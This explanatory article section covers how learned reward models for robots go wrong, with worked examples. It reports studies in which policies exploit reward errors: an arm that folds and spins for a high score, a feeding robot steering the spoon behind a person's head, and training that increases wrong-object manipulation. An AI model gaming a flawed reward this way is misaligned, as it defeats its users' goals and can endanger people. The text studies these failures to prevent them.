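Suppose the data contain 999 trips through B and one to C. The true reward for C is 0, but the learned reward is 2, and the other learned rewards are exactly right. The average error is 2/1,000, or 0.002 per trip, which would look excellent in any test on similar data. But a machine that maximises the learned reward goes to C every time and gets a true reward of 0, when it could have got 0.9.

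A policy optimised for the learned reward visits different states from the demonstrator. The demonstrator's behaviour determines how much each error in the reward counts in the test, but optimisation seeks out the states where the learned reward is highest, which may be where it is most overestimated. The D-REX paper's condition for beating a demonstrator avoids this problem by using the largest error in any state instead of the average, but a user cannot check the condition in advance.

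The rarer C is, the lower the average error must be. If a share p of the trips goes to C, an average error of e allows an error as large as e/p there. An overestimate of more than 0.9 at C can change the machine's choice, so the average error must stay below 0.9p to rule this out. If one trip in a thousand goes to C, the limit is 0.0009. If nobody ever goes to C, the limit is zero, and even a reward with no error on the data can send the machine there.

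## Robot reward models trained mostly on successful behaviour

The states missing from a robot's data are mostly failures. Many robotics teams now use a general reward model, a neural network that takes an instruction and a video of a robot and scores how well the robot is doing. They use the scores to train the robot or to choose between actions it might take, so behaviour the model overrates becomes more common. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) argue in *Position* that these models overrate bad behaviour because developers train them mainly on successes.

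Failures are scarce partly because a robot has to fail in real time and may break something, whereas a language model can easily generate thousands of bad answers. Teams also tend to discard the failures they do record, because they mostly train robots by imitation and want good examples.

### Where scores and people disagree

Tian and colleagues tested three models that work in different ways:

- ReWiND learns from successful demonstrations, with a target score that rises steadily from 0 to 1 over each video. Its training also includes artificial failures, made by altering those videos, with a target of 0.
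- GVL prompts a general vision-language model, in this case GPT-5, to score each frame from 0 to 100. The frames come in random order, so the model cannot simply give later ones higher scores.
- Dopamine is a vision-language model that its developers trained further to estimate progress, using a picture of the finished task.

The test videos came from RoboArena, a project in which people at several sites run robot policies on real tasks and score each run from 0 to 100. The test used 723 tasks with two to six runs each. When a person had given two runs different scores, Tian and colleagues checked whether the model's total reward ranked the runs in the same order, which random guessing would get right half the time.

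On the 427 tasks that involved picking something up and putting it down, the models agreed with people on 72–77% of pairs. Agreement fell to the low or mid 60s for turning objects and pouring, and to 52–62% for using tools, such as wiping a whiteboard.

These figures do not measure how often the models overrated bad behaviour, because a model can also get a pair wrong by underrating the better run. The direct evidence for overrating is a few example videos. In one, a robot lifts a lid and knocks it into a bowl that the robot was told to avoid, and all three models give high scores. In another, a robot pours nuts from a cup and some land beside the plate, but the scores from ReWiND and GVL keep rising.

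### What one spill can teach

Suppose a reward model for pouring nuts has two features. Let p be how much of the pouring is finished, from 0 to 1, and let q be the share of the nuts that land on the table. The model's score is

$$r = p + wq,$$

and training has to find the weight w. In a successful video no nuts land on the table, so q is 0 and every value of w gives the same score. A million more successful videos would not change this. If training happens to leave w at 0, a robot that tips every nut onto the table scores 1, the same as a robot that spills none.

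Suppose the data also includes one run in which the robot spills everything (p = 1, q = 1), and a person judges it worse than stopping halfway without a spill (p = 0.5, q = 0). Then 1 + w must be less than 0.5, so w is below −0.5. One clumsy run can therefore be more useful than any number of expert ones. But if the person labels the spill a success, the model's target for it is 1, so w is 0 and the model learns that spilling doesn't matter.

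Artificial failures may not make up for the lack of real ones. For example, a successful pour played backwards shows nuts rising from the plate into the cup, not nuts spilled on the table.

Tian and colleagues added real failures to GVL's prompt. Written descriptions of common failures made little difference. Descriptions with video frames improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks such as picking and pushing, but did not help with the hardest ones. Adding frame-by-frame scores for the failed run as well raised accuracy by about 10%, even for pouring and tool use. They produced those scores by querying GVL ten times and keeping an answer that agreed with the human preference.

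The example failures came from the same tasks on which the researchers then tested GVL, so somebody had already judged bad behaviour at each task. The result is therefore weaker evidence that failures at one task help with another. It does count against the objection that vision-language models have already seen plenty of accidents on the internet, because GVL should not have needed the examples if general knowledge of accidents were enough.

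Nobody necessarily has to label each failure. Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, combine demonstrations of success with unlabelled runs by the robot, some good and some bad. Say that half of the unlabelled runs are successes, that 30% of all the unlabelled runs include a spill, and that none of the demonstrations do. If the robot's successes look like the demonstrations, all the spills must come from its failures, so the share of failures with a spill is

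$$\frac{0.3 - 0.5 \times 0}{1 - 0.5} = 0.6.$$

A classifier can then learn that spilling is a sign of failure. The calculation requires an estimate of the robot's success rate and demonstrators who are good at the task. If the demonstrators also spill in 30% of their runs, the estimated spill rate in failures is (0.3 − 0.15)/0.5, which is again 30%. The classifier then learns nothing about spilling, because the rate is the same in successes and failures.

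### A feature that accompanies success

A reward can also fail even when the data include bad behaviour. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained rewards on three simulated tasks: reaching a target with a robot arm, feeding a person with a spoon and scratching an itch on someone's arm. They made runs of varying quality by adding noise to an expert policy, much as D-REX does, and labelled 52,326 pairs by the true reward. They then trained one robot on the learned reward and another on the true one.

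| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on new pairs | Success after training on learned reward | Success after training on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

On the reaching task, the robot that trained on the learned reward learned to fold its arm and spin. It scored 45.0 by that reward, whereas the competent robot scored 3.4, so the robots had not simply failed to optimise the learned reward.

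The feeding task shows how this happens. Let x be the spoon's position in centimetres relative to the mouth, positive in front and negative behind. The correct reward is −|x|, which falls as the spoon gets farther from the mouth. Nearly all the runs approached from the front, where −x gives the same values. Ten centimetres behind the mouth, however, −|x| is −10 and −x is +10, which is higher than the 0 for reaching the mouth. The learned reward depended on the signed difference rather than the distance, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head, and sometimes behind it.

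Bad data helps only if it includes enough examples of the failure that the mistaken reward will push the robot towards. The training set contained spilled food and flailing arms, and the learned reward correctly ranked them low. But it had too few runs with the spoon behind the mouth, which would have distinguished −|x| from −x.

Removing irrelevant inputs also helps. The true reward for reaching did not depend on the angles and speeds of the arm's joints, and performance improved greatly when Tien and colleagues removed these inputs. But somebody has to know which inputs are irrelevant, as Abbeel and Ng's designer did when choosing the features. Accuracy on held-out comparisons is not a reliable check, since some rewards with more than 99% accuracy still led to bad policies.

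Even a correct reward does not rule out this kind of confusion. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) describes the video game CoinRun, in which the coin is always on the right during training. Agents can learn to run right instead of going for the coin, even though they were rewarded for getting it.

### Twenty-seven evaluators

Later tests show how widespread these problems are. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, reviewed 114 methods and tested 27 evaluators, including general vision-language models, on 1,117 videos of real robots. They note that the large robot datasets still consist mostly of successes, although newer ones include failures. RoboMIND, for example, records about 5,000 failed runs and their causes.

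Annotators marked when a robot made progress and when it lost progress, for example by dropping an object. Liang and colleagues then checked whether each evaluator's score fell at those setbacks. The table gives results for a few of the evaluators and for a control that uses only elapsed time.

| Evaluator | Agreement with elapsed time in successful runs (maximum 1) | Setbacks detected | Reported setbacks that were real |
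|---|---|---|---|
| Clock only | 1.00 | 0% | none reported |
| RoboReward-4B | 0.81 | 4% | 21% |
| Robometer-4B | 0.83 | 26% | 18% |
| GVL, with Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.79 | 42% | 17% |
| Flora-Rewarder-27B | 0.92 | 47% | 17% |
| VLAC-Cut-30B | 0.70 | 27% | 28% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, shown frames in order | 0.90 | 24% | 74% |

Researchers often judge a reward model by the first column, where the clock scores higher than every model. About 90% of the changes were progress, so setbacks reported at random would be correct about 10% of the time. Most of the specialised models did only somewhat better than that. GPT-6.1 Sol was usually right when it reported a setback, but it missed three-quarters of the setbacks that occurred.

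Liang and colleagues also measured something close to the rate of overrating that Tian and colleagues left open. They counted how many failed runs each model scored at least as high as the median fully successful run of the same task. In these failed runs, the robot either made the motions of the task without any effect, such as wiping with an empty gripper, or used the wrong object or destination. VLAC-Cut and two other models scored half or more of the runs that high, while Flora-Rewarder, GPT-6.1 Sol and Robometer did so for few. The researchers chose these cases because they are difficult, so the shares are weak evidence of how often a robot in ordinary use would be overrated.

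VLAC-Cut was trained on failures and recoveries, which may explain why the rises and falls in its reward matched the task better than those of the other specialised single-camera models. It still gave full credit for the wrong outcome. A dropped block is visibly a setback, but recognising that a block placed neatly on the wrong plate is an error requires checking the instruction.

Some of the difficulty comes from limited camera views. Nearly every evaluator did worse when the view hid the decisive moment, and none had a way to indicate that it lacked the evidence to judge. Extra cameras helped models built to use them. These results give some support to another objection to Tian and colleagues, that reward models need better sensors more than they need bad data. Tian and colleagues reply that people can judge the same behaviour without sensing force or touch.

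The strongest models are already useful for choosing the best of several finished runs. The run with the highest final score from GPT-6.1 Sol or Flora-Rewarder was the most complete at least three-quarters of the time, compared with less than half for a random choice. Training a robot on the scores is riskier because the robot searches for behaviour that the model overrates. *CriticHack* (2026) trained robots this way in simulation. One task was to open a middle drawer while the drawer above it was already partly open. According to Liang and colleagues, such training can raise both the success rate and the number of failures in which the robot manipulates the wrong object.

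### Guessing what the demonstrator meant

One remedy is to work out the purpose of a demonstration and use that purpose to interpret unfamiliar situations. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of someone who shows a robot how to pack a paintbrush for an art class. Later the robot finds modelling clay, a toothbrush and a dish scrubber. The scrubber looks most like a paintbrush and the toothbrush has the most similar name, but the person would want the robot to pack the clay.

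GIFT handles this in four steps:

1. Fit a reward to the demonstrations with maximum-entropy IRL.
2. Give a language model, GPT-4o, a written record of the demonstrations and of a default behaviour, such as taking the shortest path, and ask what the person was trying to do.
3. In a new scene, have the language model match each object to one from the demonstrations that serves the same purpose, or mark it as irrelevant.
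4. Score the robot's behaviour as if the familiar objects were there.

The reward function never changes. If the language model matches clay to the paintbrush, packing clay earns whatever packing the paintbrush earned.

Amin and colleagues tested this on four simulated tasks: carrying a mug past electronics, sweeping paper away from a spill, packing a bag and putting things in a drawer. They used more than 50 objects and tested each task on objects not in its training set. For each scene they made 250 pairs of runs and asked which run the person would prefer. GIFT beat the next best method by about 7% on the first two tasks and about 20% on the other two. The competing methods matched objects by appearance, by the wording of their descriptions, or with the same language model but without the inferred purpose. The comparison with the last method is the most informative because it suggests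 that the gain comes from the demonstrations and not just from GPT-4o's general knowledge.

The simulated person had a known reward and one clear purpose. When two of the tasks were run on a real robot arm, GIFT again favoured the right objects, such as clay for the art bag and a phone for a drawer of valuables.

Amin and colleagues also prove a bound on the error from swapping one object for another, assuming that the reward changes little between states the method rates as similar. If the language model has misidentified the person's purpose, that assumption is false and the bound does not apply.

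Such a misreading is more likely when the person does not know her reward. Suppose she is packing for her first art class and takes a paintbrush because it is the only thing she recognises. GPT-4o might infer that she wants art supplies, in which case the robot packs clay, or that she wants only painting supplies, in which case it leaves the clay behind. Her choice fits both guesses, and she may not yet know whether she likes clay. GPT-4o is prompted to list three specific motivations in order of likelihood, with no option to answer that she has none. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that GIFT cannot yet express uncertainty or decline to answer.

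The missing knowledge then comes from GPT-4o's estimate of what people with paintbrushes usually want. This is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann showed to be necessary, and it will often be sensible, though it would suit an unusual person badly. It also doesn't correct errors in the original reward. If the demonstrations put too small a penalty on carrying coffee over a laptop, GIFT will apply the same small penalty to carrying tea over a phone.

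In *Beyond Pixels*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026) present FLORA, which measures task progress without guessing at the demonstrators' motives. FLORA tracks how objects move relative to each other in five demonstrations and has a language model write a short program that measures progress. It adds the program's output to the reward as a shaping term, which leaves the best policy unchanged. That guarantee requires an existing signal of whether the task has succeeded, so it does not help when the goal is unknown.

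### Judging imagined behaviour

A person can also say what she thinks of a failure before it happens. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, train a model of how the world responds to actions and use it to invent trajectories. The user labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe, and several neural networks learn to predict the labels. The method, ReQueST, looks for four kinds of trajectory:

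- ones on which the networks disagree most
- ones with the highest predicted reward, which expose behaviour that the reward model overrates
- ones with the lowest predicted reward, which add examples of danger
- ones that differ most from everything the user has already labelled.

Each search maximises

$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau),$$

where J measures how well the trajectory τ fits the kind being sought, p(τ) is its probability under the model of the world, and λ sets how realistic it must be. With λ at zero, the user may see something incomprehensible. With a very large λ, she sees only ordinary behaviour.

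The search for high predicted reward might have exposed the mistake in the feeding task. It would have produced a motion that sent the spoon behind someone's head, and the user could have labelled that as bad even without knowing how to write a reward for feeding.

In a simulated navigation task, the reward model learned to recognise every unsafe state, and the resulting agent never entered one. The comparison methods learned to recognise none, and their agents failed 75% of the time. The users were also simulated and always had an answer. The model of the world learned from random behaviour, which could be dangerous on a real robot. Reddy and colleagues suggest using safe expert demonstrations instead, but then that model would have to predict crashes without having seen one.

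Reddy and colleagues explicitly assume that the user knows the rewards and the unsafe states. This is reasonable for a car leaving the road, since people know that is bad without having crashed. It is less reasonable for the newcomer, who cannot tell from an imagined lunch whether she would enjoy the food. ReQueST would still ask her to choose between good, neutral and unsafe, with no option for "I don't know", and would train on her guess as if she knew. The search for disagreement makes this worse because it favours situations unlike those she has already judged, where her guesses are likely to be least reliable.
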